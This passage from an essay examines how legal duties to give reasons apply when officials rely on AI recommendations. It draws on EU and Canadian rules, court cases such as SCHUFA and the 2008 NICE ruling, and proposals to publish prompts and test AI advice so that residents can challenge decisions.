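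### Reasons that someone can challenge

Trials and assemblies depend on officials choosing to hold them. A legal duty to give reasons applies even when officials would rather not.

Several rules cover AI that only advises the person making the final decision. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that assist officials' judgment as well as those that replace it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of certain important decisions made about them on the basis of a high-risk system's output. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan.

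These rules protect individuals, such as a person denied a bank loan, and mostly don't apply when a council ends a program for everyone. For general policies, an official's signature does much more to meet the legal requirements, because the official who signs is legally the decision-maker and can usually adopt whatever reasons the AI system has drafted.

Courts sometimes examine whether the government's stated reasons for a decision are the real ones. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked the government from adding a citizenship question to the census because its official explanation appeared contrived. A court could similarly block a decision if an official followed an AI recommendation and thought of a justification later. But in the census case, the judges had unusually clear evidence of how officials had reached their decision. Without a record of the official's prompts and the AI system's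 responses, a court would have little to compare the stated reasons with.

The most useful precedent for testing models is a 2008 British case about a drug for Alzheimer's disease. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments, had restricted the drug's use partly because of an economic model. NICE let the manufacturer, Eisai, read the model but not run it. The Court of Appeal ruled this unfair because Eisai needed a working version to test how far the results depended on the assumptions. Such a rule would have helped HUD's committee, which had to judge *Urban Dynamics* without being able to run it.

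Publishing a model lets other people find errors its author missed. Sterman examined the published equations of an early climate-economy model by the economist William Nordhaus and found that 36 percent of carbon dioxide emissions disappeared from it. This made warming look less serious and favored the model's conclusion that carbon taxes should be low. Nordhaus's later version accounts for the missing carbon. Sterman still objected to many of its other assumptions, which he could do only because Nordhaus had published them.

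Nobody can read a language model's parameters in this way. A city could instead publish which version of the system it used, the prompts, the documents it supplied and every answer it received, including the ones it didn't like. Challengers could then run the system themselves and check whether rewording the question changes the recommendation. The company would have to keep that version available for as long as people can bring a challenge.

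A strict duty to explain would rule out any recommendation that nobody understands, even if confidence in it is 83 percent and rejecting it costs the average family $1,300 a year. The law can avoid much of this cost by accepting test results as reasons. Doctors used lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing how it worked, because patients taking it did better in trials. Officials could similarly justify ending the housing program by publishing the results of two successful pilots, and residents could challenge how the city ran the pilots.

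If nobody can explain the recommendation and the city can't safely test it, the city should usually decline it and write down what the system predicted would happen if it did. Suppose the system forecast that unemployment would rise to 10 percent within three years if the program stayed open. Because the city kept the program, it can check that forecast. If unemployment stays at 7 percent, part of the case for ending the program was wrong. If it reaches 10 percent, the city still won't know what would have happened without the program, but it will have more reason to reconsider the recommendation.
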